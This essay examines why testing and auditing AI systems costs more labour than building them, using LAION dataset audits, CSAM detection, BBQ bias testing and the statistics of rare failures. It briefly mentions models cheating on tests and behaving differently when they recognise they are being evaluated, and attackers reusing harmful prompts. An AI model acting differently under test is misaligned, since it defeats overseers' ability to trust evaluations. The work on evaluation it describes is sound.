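# Why testing and auditing AI systems takes more labour and gets fewer resources than building them

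## What testing and auditing involve, and what the claim says

Testing an AI system, which researchers call evaluation, means giving it tasks and scoring the results to learn what it can do or tends to do. An audit is a more formal, structured check of a dataset, a model or a developer against a stated question or standard, and it ends in a reported finding. Most audits include evaluations. Regulators, customers and the public depend on both, since few of them can examine a model themselves. Since at least 2021, some of the researchers who do this work have argued that checking an AI system takes more effort than making one, while the makers get the money and the credit. How far they are right depends a good deal on which tasks are compared, and that is hard to judge without some idea of the work on each side.

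### Making a model and checking one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a general-purpose model in overlapping stages. They first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a format that a model can learn from. The model then learns general patterns from the data during pre-training, which uses large amounts of computing power ("compute"). Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's behaviour for use. After release, the developer monitors the model and updates it. Some of this work is heavy manual labour, because people label examples by hand for data curation and certain kinds of fine-tuning, and the claim has to allow for that labour.

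Checking an AI system has its own sequence of steps. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a recent step-by-step guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, outlines much the same steps. In an ordinary example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested its own models for social bias in 2023. Its *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) is an unusually frank account of how that went.

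The evaluator first chooses a question. The Network asks evaluators to define precisely what they will measure before any testing starts, and to note what the definition leaves out. "Is the model biased?" is too vague. Anthropic wanted to know whether its models relied on negative stereotypes about protected groups.

The evaluator then builds or picks a test, often a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that allows comparison between models. Anthropic picked the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a multiple-choice test that covers nine social dimensions. Its developers had put about two person-years into it, spread over eight people and six months. Anthropic's staff then took months to implement BBQ and compare it with several similar tests before they were convinced that it measured social bias well. Anyone choosing a benchmark has to check whether the models under test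 were trained on its questions, and whether it is saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. A score of 10 per cent also means little without a human baseline, which is a measure of how well people do the same tasks or how long they take.

The third step is to get access to the model. Black-box access lets an evaluator only send inputs and see outputs, while white-box access also lets them inspect the model's internals. Anthropic could skip this step because it owned the models, but an outside evaluator has to ask for access.

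The evaluator then runs the test. A run is one attempt by a model at one task, and a full evaluation is a pass through a whole benchmark. Anthropic found no working open-source version of BBQ, so one of its best engineers spent an uninterrupted week implementing and testing it. Evaluators usually have to do some tuning as well, because a badly worded prompt can hide what a model can do. As a rule of thumb, the Network recommends that they explore with two to five items, tune their prompts and settings on 70 to 80 per cent of the benchmark, and keep the other 20 to 30 per cent unseen for the final score. Some systems are agents, models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. To test an agent, the evaluator also needs a scaffold, the software around the model that lets it act.

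Testers also have to judge the results, and Anthropic nearly got this wrong with BBQ, which gives a bias score between −1 and 1, with 0 meaning no bias. Some of the models scored 0, and staff took this as progress. Then one of BBQ's main developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether anyone had checked that the models were answering the questions at all. They were not. The scores were correct, but the models scored 0 only because they gave no answers, which also made them useless. Testers ordinarily guard against such mistakes by reading transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during its runs. Transcripts can also reveal cheating or evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition can change how the model behaves.

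Last, the evaluator writes a report. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this report state who the auditors were and their background, the scope and method of the audit, what access and resources the auditors had, who chose and paid them, and how, and who reviewed the work.

In the BBQ case, building and choosing the test took most of the time, and the interpretation nearly went wrong. The Network's guide deals with ready-made tests that a machine can grade, and leaves out both building tests and interpreting results. NIST recommends automated benchmarks as particularly useful where time, expertise or resources are short. That seems fair for the steps between building a test and interpreting its results, but it is much less obvious for building and interpretation themselves. Some evaluations don't use a benchmark. In red teaming, people try to make a system fail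 or behave harmfully to find its weaknesses, and there may be no fixed list of questions to automate.

### What auditors check, and for whom

"Audit" covers several different jobs. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and separated those that examined training or benchmark data from those that examined a product, a model or an algorithm. A dataset auditor checks what is in the data and may never examine a model. A model auditor studies how a model behaves by querying it or looking inside it. Other studies in the survey looked at the setting around a system, for example through workshops with front-line staff and families affected by child welfare algorithms.

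Auditing a developer is different again because it assesses an organisation, and the evidence is likely to include documents and information from staff as well as test scores. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies, with graded levels of assurance. A finding about how much labour one of these jobs takes does not by itself show how much the others take.

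An auditor's relationship to the developer matters as much as what is being audited. Developers test their own models, as Anthropic did with BBQ, and also hire contractors to test them. Independent evaluators are people or bodies that are neither the developer nor under its control. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works within the developer, with access to its systems and staff. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Birhane and colleagues define an "internal auditor" as anyone with a contractual relationship to the audit target, including an outside firm. Under this definition, even the "independent auditors" required by the European Union's Digital Services Act are internal.

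A hired auditor has a formal route to information, but the company under audit often selects and pays the auditor. An auditor without a contract can choose the question freely but struggles to get the information. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe a spectrum with a few embedded evaluators who have significant access at one end and many third-party auditors who have more independence but less access at the other.

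An outside audit also takes labour from the developer, so counting only the auditor's hours understates the total. When the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, tested Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic expected a straightforward collaboration but ended up providing full-time scientific and engineering help, which took staff away from its own evaluations.

### The claim

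*Into the LAION's Den*, a dataset audit by Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), states the claim most plainly. It says that assembling large datasets "requires relatively fewer resources, time, and effort than auditing, investigating, and 'cleaning' them". It adds that corporations and large institutes with abundant computing power assemble the datasets, while critical scholars with few resources do most of the investigation and cleaning.

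The claim groups auditing with cleaning. An auditor can estimate how common hateful captions are from a sample, but someone cleaning the dataset has to find and remove all of them. Cleaning could therefore take an enormous amount of work even if auditing took a modest amount, so evidence about cleaning is weak evidence about auditing. The remark about rich builders also fits this case only loosely. LAION, the project behind the two collections of captioned images that the paper examines, was an open-source effort that appealed for donations, though companies sponsored its larger release.

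*Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) had described three asymmetries two years earlier. The first was in effort, because free tools had made it easy to crawl the web while careful filtering remained laborious. This included the work of "detoxifying" models trained on the data, so the paper had already extended the idea from datasets to models. The second was that researchers rapidly adopt ideas that promise faster training or better accuracy but are slow to act on revelations about unethical data. The third was the emotional toll on people who have to look at violent and pornographic images all day, which can't be measured in hours or dollars.

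*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes a "resource-information asymmetry" in legal challenges to models alleged to discriminate. Claimants generally have fewer resources, less expertise and less knowledge of the model than the company they challenge, yet they bear the burden of proof. A claimant may want to train a comparable model to show that a less discriminatory one was possible, but the developer holds the necessary details as trade secrets. Checking a model can therefore involve building another one, with fewer resources and less information than the developer had. Goyal and colleagues extend the question to language models, asking how much access, data and compute an auditor needs.

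These authors are not all saying the same thing. Three claims run together in their work, and it pays to keep them apart:

- Testing takes more labour than making for each unit of confidence gained.
- Testing receives less money, staff and compute.
- The people who test receive less credit than the people who build.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. If a government funded testing generously, the second claim would be false but the first would be unaffected. Researchers could become famous for a benchmark and still lack the money to run it on next year's models. The first claim appears in the 2023 sentence about assembly and auditing, and a version of the second appears in the remark about scholars with few resources. The clearest early statement of the third is the 2021 asymmetry of "advances", though slowness to act on a finding is not quite the same as a lack of credit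 for it. The resource-information asymmetry is mainly about resources and knowledge, and it could exist even where the audit itself was easy.

### More labour than what?

The first claim, that testing and auditing are more labour-intensive than building, is the hardest to pin down because it is false on one natural reading, that they cost more in total. Developers spend far more on training a frontier model, one with the most advanced capabilities of its day, than anyone spends on testing it.

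The claim that testing takes more labour can mean that it uses more human work per dollar spent. In an invented example, a developer spends $100 million on training, of which $20 million goes on wages and the rest on chips and electricity, while an evaluator spends $2 million, of which $1.6 million goes on wages. The developer buys more than twelve times as much human work, measured in wages, but testing is four times as labour-intensive, because 80 cents of each dollar goes on wages rather than 20. Economists ordinarily use "labour-intensive" in this sense. On this reading, the claim could become less true without testing becoming any easier, for instance if evaluators began to spend heavily on compute.

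"More labour" can also mean more work for each claim established. This seems closer to what the auditors have in mind, but it needs more care because makers produce an artefact, while checkers produce a statement that someone has good reason to believe. Anthropic's engineer needed a week to produce a bias score, which did not establish that the models were unbiased. The work of checking the score is also part of the work needed to establish that. The amount of work varies with the claim, too. One example is enough to show that a dataset contains some pornography, but showing that it contains none may require checking everything in it.

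Goyal and colleagues offer a way to make this reading exact. They treat an audit as a bundle of resources *r*, made up of a level of access, a number of queries and a size for the auditor's own analysis model, and they write *P*(*r*) for the best audit quality they can find with that bundle. For example, an audit may have to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, to within an average error of 0.01. A "level curve" joins the different bundles that reach that standard. Once each resource has a price, the cheapest bundle on the curve gives the cost of that claim at that quality. Queries and compute mattered more for estimating the gap, while access mattered more for catching a developer who reports false outputs, so no single price applies to all audits. A better method might achieve higher quality with the same resources, which makes this cost an upper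 limit. The three resources don't include human work, so the method can show what an auditor needs to have but not how many hours the auditor will spend.

The third reading is that testing costs more than the tester can afford. This depends on the tester's budget, so it can be true even when the cost would be trivial for a developer. The complaint about scholars with few resources is largely of this kind. A grant or a donation of compute would address it, even if checking each claim still took as much labour.

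To apply any of the three readings to real audits, we would want to know what resources past audits used, but auditors rarely publish this. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by third parties, and only seven specified the access, compute or time the auditors had.

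## Why a web-scale dataset is cheaper to collect than to check

The argument over unequal effort began with large collections of captioned images. The makers and auditors of two of these, LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, both published a good deal about how they worked, so the labour on each side can be compared.

### How LAION collected its images

*LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes how LAION's volunteers made the first collection. They began with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of billions of web pages that is free for researchers to use. Their scripts pulled out every image that had "alt text", the short description that web authors add for people who can't see the picture. The scripts then downloaded the images and discarded duplicates, tiny files and captions of fewer than five characters.

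The main filter was CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, or vectors. The cosine of the angle between the vectors measures how well the text fits the image, with a maximum of 1. LAION dropped every pair that scored below 0.3, a threshold it chose after people had judged the matches at different values. It also used CLIP to tag "not safe for work" (NSFW) images, which mostly means pornography, and deleted tagged images that seemed to involve children. LAION published the links, captions and tags, about 50 GB of data, and left users to download the pictures themselves.

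Little of this work needed a person. One graphics card and 100 single-core download workers could add up to 25 million pairs a day. At that rate, collecting all 413 million pairs would take about 17 days, although the project took a few months. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022) describes a similar process for the next collection, which reduced more than 50 billion candidates to 5.85 billion pairs. The 2.3 billion pairs with English captions make up LAION-2B-en. Ten machines downloaded all the LAION-5B images in a week.

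In 2021 LAION told donors that every $5,000 would add at least a billion image-text pairs, according to an audit by Birhane and colleagues that year. That is about 0.0005 cents per pair. The figure was a fundraising forecast, and it probably leaves out the programmers' time and the machines that volunteers lent. LAION also got the web archive and CLIP for free, though both had taken other people a great deal of work. But even at a hundred times the price, a pair would have cost only 0.05 cents.

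### What the auditors checked

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe began their 2021 audit by entering ordinary words such as "Asian" and "aunty" into LAION's own search page, which returned pornography. The search engine might have ranked the worst images first, so they also downloaded the 32 files of links and captions. Of the 34,516 entries that contained "desi", a word for people and things from South Asia, 34 per cent had a term such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or web address. LAION had tagged most of these entries as unlikely to be NSFW.

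This check took little work, but it was rough. The list of terms included "hot", so if the script matched parts of words, it also counted every "photo" and "hotel". The auditors themselves say the job needs much more sophisticated techniques. Someone would have to look at the pictures, or a sample of them, to find out how many of those entries were actually pornographic.

The auditors exposed a fault in the main filter by giving CLIP a single photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions. The accurate caption scored 0.28, and one that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. LAION's threshold would have dropped the pair with the accurate caption and kept the one with the false caption. This example can't show how often the same error happened across 413 million pairs.

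The three asymmetries, in effort, in "advances" and in emotional toll, come from this audit. To illustrate the first, the auditors compare the $5,000 figure with two earlier datasets, whose makers used a range of specialised tools to filter images, captions and the match between them. They say this can cost far more than $5,000 per billion images, but they give no price, so the size of the gap is unknown. For the second, they cite ImageNet, a collection of under 15 million images released in 2009. Its curators recommended removing about 2,700 categories only in 2019, and other researchers kept using the unfiltered version. The auditors argue that if a well-known team struggled at that size, cleaning billions of image-caption pairs would take an astronomical effort. But some of the ten-year delay must reflect a lack of interest in work that Birhane, in *Clean up web datasets*, calls underfunded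 and underappreciated.

In 2023 Birhane and colleagues tested whether LAION-2B-en had proportionally more hateful text than the smaller LAION-400M. They sampled 100,000 captions from each of the datasets' 160 files, 16 million in total, and ran them through pysentimiento, an open-source classifier. It gives each caption separate probabilities of being hateful, of targeting a particular group and of being aggressive, and a caption failed if any of the three exceeded 0.5. The failure rate was 0.298 per cent in LAION-400M (95 per cent confidence interval 0.292 to 0.304) and 0.344 per cent in LAION-2B-en (0.341 to 0.347). The reported rise of 12 per cent is cautious, because it compares the bottom of the second interval with the top of the first. It is harder to attribute the rise to size, since LAION had also relaxed its CLIP threshold for English from 0.3 to 0.28.

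The intervals are narrow because the sample was huge, but they account only for sampling error, not for the classifier's mistakes. Measuring those mistakes requires people to read captions. For example, pysentimiento gave a hate score of 0.9 to a political headline about "illegal immigrants" and President Biden's spending, and readers could easily disagree about whether it is hateful.

The audit examined only text, partly because text files are small. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, puts the files of links and captions at 54 GB and 321 GB. The caption audit puts a full download of LAION-2B-en at 6.2 terabytes (TB), which looks low. Schuhmann gives 10 TB for LAION-400M alone, with every image shrunk to 256 pixels square, which would imply more than 50 TB for LAION-2B-en.

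The auditors also noticed that many of the images were screenshots. They said they could not estimate how many, because image-analysis services were too expensive and downloading everything took too much computing power. These obstacles seem to me to prevent only an exact count, since a random sample of tens of thousands of images would have given a good estimate without a full download.

The companion paper also tested the data indirectly, through models that the OpenCLIP project had already trained on each dataset. The auditors ran two of these models on 597 photographs of faces, with eight possible labels, seven of them offensive. The model trained on LAION-400M labelled 14 per cent of the Black men "criminal", and the one trained on LAION-2B-en labelled 77 per cent. A single pair of models is weak evidence about what caused the difference. Still, the auditors could run the test with so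 few photographs because somebody else had paid to train the models.

### Estimating a rate and removing every item

A reviewer who judged one image a second, without breaks or mistakes, would need about 111,000 hours to check 400 million images, or 56 person-years of 2,000 hours each. All of LAION-5B would take more than 800 person-years.

Now suppose that the reviewer only wants to know what share of the images is harmful. If the true share *p* is about 1 per cent, and the estimate should fall within a margin *d* of 0.1 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, the required random sample is

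*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² = 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001² ≈ 38,000.

Checking the sample at one image a second takes under 11 hours. The formula does not include the size of the dataset, so a sample of the same size would be enough for LAION-5B.

The sample would not let the reviewer remove most of the harmful images. It would turn up about 380 of them, out of 4 million in the collection. The reviewer would know fairly precisely how many were left but not where they were.

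LAION ran a small check of this kind, labelling 3,456 images by hand, which takes less than an hour at one a second. It found 12 NSFW images, of which the automatic tag had caught only 4. If the sample was random, the true share was probably between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent, or roughly 800,000 to 2.5 million images. Schuhmann concluded that a rate below 1 per cent was not an issue. That may be fair for a researcher who wants to train a model, but anyone who has to remove the images would still need to find them.

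Software can check every image in a web-scale dataset, but it makes errors. For LAION-5B, 32 graphics processors computed CLIP vectors for all 5.85 billion images in a week, and LAION's improved NSFW classifier works from those vectors. An automatic pass over the whole dataset therefore costs about as little as collecting it did. The classifier was right on 96 per cent of a hand-labelled test set, half safe and half unsafe, and it flagged 2.9 per cent of the English images, about 67 million. If 67 million images really were unsafe and the classifier missed 4 per cent of them, 2.7 million would remain. In the Hugging Face discussion *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, mattmdjaga asked about the filtering of one LAION dataset, and a LAION member replied that nobody could filter every example "short of hiring people to review each image".

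A cheaper option is to delete far more than necessary. Schuhmann reports that LAION's filters for possibly illegal images also removed many harmless ones, and that this was acceptable because so many other images were available. At half a thousandth of a cent per pair, a developer can afford to discard many good pairs along with each bad one. This may harm people whose pictures and languages the filter handles badly. Birhane and colleagues warn in the 2023 caption audit that filters can erase marginalised groups from a dataset.

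### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that LAION-5B contained many hundreds of known instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). According to Fortune (2023), he had started investigating in September, after another researcher saw suspicious keywords in the captions of a public dataset and tipped him off.

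The abuse images that outside experts confirmed made up about one entry in six million, so a random sample of 38,000 would almost certainly have contained none. Thiel had to narrow the search, and he started from links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) puts the number of entries examined at more than 32 million, about half of one per cent of the dataset.

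He then used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that computes a fingerprint, or hash, for each image and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. It can recognise similar pictures as well as exact copies. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports 27 matches in the first segment of the data. Thiel searched for the nearest neighbours of those matches, meaning images with similar vectors, and got 2,773 results. He ended up with 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them.

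The Stanford team never looked at the images. They reported the matches to a US child-protection organisation, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. A small team could search the dataset in a few months because people at such organisations had long before done the much larger job of viewing and cataloguing the known images.

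LAION withdrew the dataset immediately, noting that it distributed only links and had applied its own filters (LAION, 2023). It released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, more than eight months later. According to LAION (2024), the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, supplied 16.2 million hashes. LAION had already computed hashes of the dataset's images in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so it could compare the lists without opening any images. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 from Stanford. It also deleted about 65 million entries that had both a very high NSFW score and suspicious keywords.

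LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound, and many of those links were probably dead. The Stanford researchers had called their own, lower count "a significant undercount". These statements conflict less than they seem to, because LAION's bound covers only material on its partners' lists of hashes, which don't include images that nobody has reported. LAION also relied on types of hash that match only identical files, so an altered copy of a known image could be missed. LAION established that the dataset no longer contains links that matched those lists as of July 2024. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the dataset contains no abuse images, and LAION itself concludes that automatic filters alone are not reliable enough to guarantee that.

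The release of Re-LAION-5B also does not change older copies. Anyone who downloaded the original has to compare it with the new version and delete whatever the new version leaves out, and no central authority can do this for them. Stanford scanned only LAION, so other public datasets may hold such images too.

More recent work on filtering suggests that a nearly clean dataset may not be good enough. Cretu et al. (2025) tested whether removing all images of children from the training data would stop people from using an image generator to make abuse material. Current detection methods could not find all the images of children. To measure how much the missed images mattered, the team used pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse material. Even when only a small percentage of the child images remained in the data, someone who chose prompts cleverly could generate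 the forbidden picture with just a few more attempts than an unfiltered model required. Results for actual abuse material might differ, but if the finding carries over, removing most of the images gives little protection, and the last few per cent take the most labour to find.

### Data that is expensive to make

Image datasets were not always scraped. Microsoft COCO, one of the older collections that Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe list, has 330,000 images with five captions each, all written by people. Visual Genome has 5.4 million descriptions of regions within about 108,000 images. The makers of ALIGN, a Google dataset of more than a billion image-text pairs, said they did without such curation because of its high cost.

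When annotators write each item, checking a dataset can take less labour than collecting it. If a person needs 30 seconds to write a caption and five seconds to check one, the 1.65 million captions in COCO would take 13,750 hours to write and about 2,300 hours to check. These timings are invented, but a checker would have to be very slow for checking to take longer than writing. Answers written by experts, such as doctors or mathematicians, cost more per item both to write and to check, because the checker needs much the same expertise. The gap between writing and checking may be smaller for these answers, and for a long proof it could vanish.

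*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers increasingly create data solely to train models. One of its examples is Ego4D, 3,670 hours of video that 923 participants recorded from their own point of view in 74 locations. Watching all of it once would take less than two person-years. Recruiting and equipping the participants and recording the video surely took more.

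They also find that the cost of data is hard to see because developers include it in the cost of the model. The published energy figure for Llama 3.1, a large open model from Meta, is 21.5 gigawatt-hours, which covers training but not collecting or preparing about 15 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). Price can also be a poor guide to labour, because a dataset can take an enormous number of hours to produce and still be cheap if the workers are poorly paid. Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, who reported low pay and no compensation for exposure to graphic content.

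Synthetic data, which AI models write, is closer to scraped data. About 40 per cent of the roughly 10 trillion tokens used to train Microsoft's Phi-4 model were synthetic. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100,000 working years to read the synthetic tokens, assuming three words to every four tokens.

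## How many trials it takes to show that a failure is rare

Someone with enough time and money could look at every image in a web-scale dataset such as LAION-5B, but nobody could try every input to a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 40 tokens, and most models accept far longer ones. Evaluators therefore have to test a sample of inputs. One harmful answer proves that a model can give harmful answers, but even a million harmless ones only put an upper limit on how often it does.

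### The 3/*p* rule

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it meets in use. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An evaluator who has seen no failures wants to rule out luck, and by convention that means a chance of no more than 5 per cent. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*,

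because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 inputs, an evaluator needs about 30,000 clean trials. For once in a million, the number is about 3 million. Anyone who wants 99 per cent confidence has to replace the 3 with 4.6.

By the same rule, *n* trials without a failure exclude only failure rates above 3/*n*. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A model that passes all 1,000 queries in a test could still fail 0.3 per cent of the time, or 3 million times in every billion queries.

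These numbers are minimums because they assume that no failures occur. If one does, the evaluator needs about 47,000 trials rather than 30,000 to support the one-in-10,000 claim. Even a model whose true failure rate is one in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

The rule gives the number of trials needed, but the labour they take depends on how each one is checked. If a program can run the model and recognise a failure, 3 million trials may take a lot of computing but very little labour. If a person has to spend a minute reading each answer, 30,000 trials take 500 hours and 3 million take 25 person-years. The number of trials needed depends on how strong a claim the evaluator wants to make, not on how much work went into the model.

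### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this limit fails about once in 10 billion hours of operation, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, and budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies. One failure would still be too few to estimate the failure rate well.

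Some engineers hoped to use the debugging record instead. As programmers fix bugs, failures become rarer, and a "reliability growth model" extends the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. On that trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and the last would take about 340,000 years to show up.

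Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and testing an input takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. They thought this would seldom help with real-time control systems. Language models seem closer to the exception, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and can state the requirement per answer rather than per ten-hour flight. A failure rate of one in a million answers is a testable claim for a chatbot if a machine can grade the answers, but it is much less testable for an agent whose runs each last hours.

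Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise finds that the levels of software reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

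The best-known version of this calculation comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the 3/*p* rule, driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

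Real cars would have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also worked out two harder cases. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Showing that the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles. If they were only 5 per cent safer, showing it would take 215 billion miles.

Less serious events are much easier to test for. Driving about 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, which would take the fleet a month, would be enough to show that its crash rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A tester could measure crashes and infer deaths from them, but that inference is valid only if the same proportion of crashes is fatal for driverless cars as for human drivers. Evaluators of language models face a similar choice when mild failures are common enough to count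 and dangerous ones are not.

### What the rule assumes

The 3/*p* rule holds only if the trials are independent, they resemble real use, and the tester recognises every failure. If the tester misses half the failures, the number of trials needed doubles.

It is easy to run trials that are not independent. Suppose an evaluator writes 300 prompts and runs each 100 times. If failures cluster on a few unusual prompts, the 30,000 runs provide little more information than 300 independent trials, which can rule out only failure rates above 1 per cent. Jones and colleagues found that the risk is often concentrated in a small share of queries.

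Making tests resemble real use is harder still, because a failure rate depends on the prompts as well as the model. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often models respond to random strings with at least 20,000 tokens. One NVIDIA model did so 54.5 per cent of the time with one method of generating the strings and 0.93 per cent with another. For some models and behaviours, the difference was about a hundredfold.

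Users also change what they ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT traffic. The rates often varied more while one model was deployed than they changed when the next model replaced it, although updates to the system's instructions may explain part of the variation.

An adversary chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random. Someone who finds a prompt that works can reuse it and pass it on, so a failure that would occur once in a million random trials may happen thousands of times in a day. Even if a prompt produces a harmful answer only 1 per cent of the time, a person who sends it 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one. The 3/*p* rule therefore also gives the number of tries an attacker needs.

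Even if the prompts stay the same, a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in use, so 3 million clean trials may describe only its behaviour under test. This problem is called evaluation awareness. Developers also keep changing their models, and strictly, the clean trials count only for the version that passed them. After each fix, the evaluator has to start again or argue that the fix made nothing worse.

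### The argument that checking is easier

Many people in AI hold almost the opposite view, that checking work usually takes less effort than producing it. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives several examples. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. An answer found by browsing hundreds of websites may take one search to confirm. Engineers spent years writing the code for a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. People can also reduce the work of checking by preparing an answer key for a maths competition or a thorough set of test cases for a program.

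Mathematicians already check AI-written proofs with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, and programmers run automatic tests on AI-written code. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that other documents will soon come with a list of properties that language models have verified, such as factual accuracy.

Wei's examples are mostly sound, but they concern checking one answer against a known standard. Someone checking a program that solves sudokus, rather than one solved sudoku, has to go back to counting trials, because the program must be right for every grid that anyone might enter. The Instagram example mixes the two kinds of check. A visitor can see that the site loads and displays photographs, but not that it will keep private messages private whatever request somebody sends it. A claim that a model is safe is like the claim about private messages.

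Wei himself mentions tasks that take longer to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet takes years even though proposing it takes a sentence. His list of what makes a task easy to verify includes general agreement on what counts as a good solution and a check that takes seconds. Many safety questions don't meet the first condition, because people disagree about which answers are harmful.

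Checks that are easy to run reduce the work in each trial, and where they exist the case that testing is laborious is much weaker. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens without them. Ordinary software usually comes with tests that an AI agent can run after every edit. When the agent writes a program for a robot, somebody has to run the robot or a simulation and then judge what happened. In one benchmark of automatic judges for such tasks, the best of 13 had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. The paper concludes that trustworthy evidence about what programs do still takes a lot of work to get, even as the programs become easy to write.

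Formal proof is an exception to the distinction between checking one answer and checking all inputs, because a single machine-checkable proof can establish that a program behaves correctly on every input. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are tractable for life-critical systems only if engineers design the systems to suit formal methods. Developers do not build large language models that way, and a proof would also need a formal definition of a harmful answer, which does not exist.

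### Ways to manage with fewer trials

One example is enough to show that a failure is possible, so skilled red teaming can replace a vast number of random trials. It cannot measure how often the failure will occur, because it deliberately favours the prompts that cause it. Jones and colleagues warn that an automated search may find failures too rare ever to come up in practice, and may miss others because it varied the wrong part of the input. A search that finds nothing is evidence of safety only to the extent that the searchers were skilled and had enough time.

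Eshra and colleagues try to search for failures without losing track of the rate. Their method, RARETRAP, splits one very rare event into a series of less rare ones:

1. Send the model 1,000 random prompts and score how severe each response is, for example by its length.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the most severe responses, and use the lowest score among them as a cut-off.
3. Make small random changes to those prompts, rejecting any change that takes the response below the cut-off, until there are 1,000 again.
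4. Repeat until the cut-off reaches the level of interest, then multiply the proportions from all the stages.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the cut-offs rose from 492 tokens to 1,022 and then 2,243. About 23 per cent of the final set reached 6,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or roughly one in 4,300. This took 3,700 queries. The same number of random prompts would probably have produced at most one response that long, too few to estimate the rate.

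The method needs failures that vary by degree, as length does. There may be no intermediate steps when a model either reveals a dangerous recipe or refuses. Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates with direct sampling in four cases, and do not claim that the estimates are accurate for much rarer events. They say the estimates can be used to compare models under the same random prompts, but not to predict how often users will see the behaviour.

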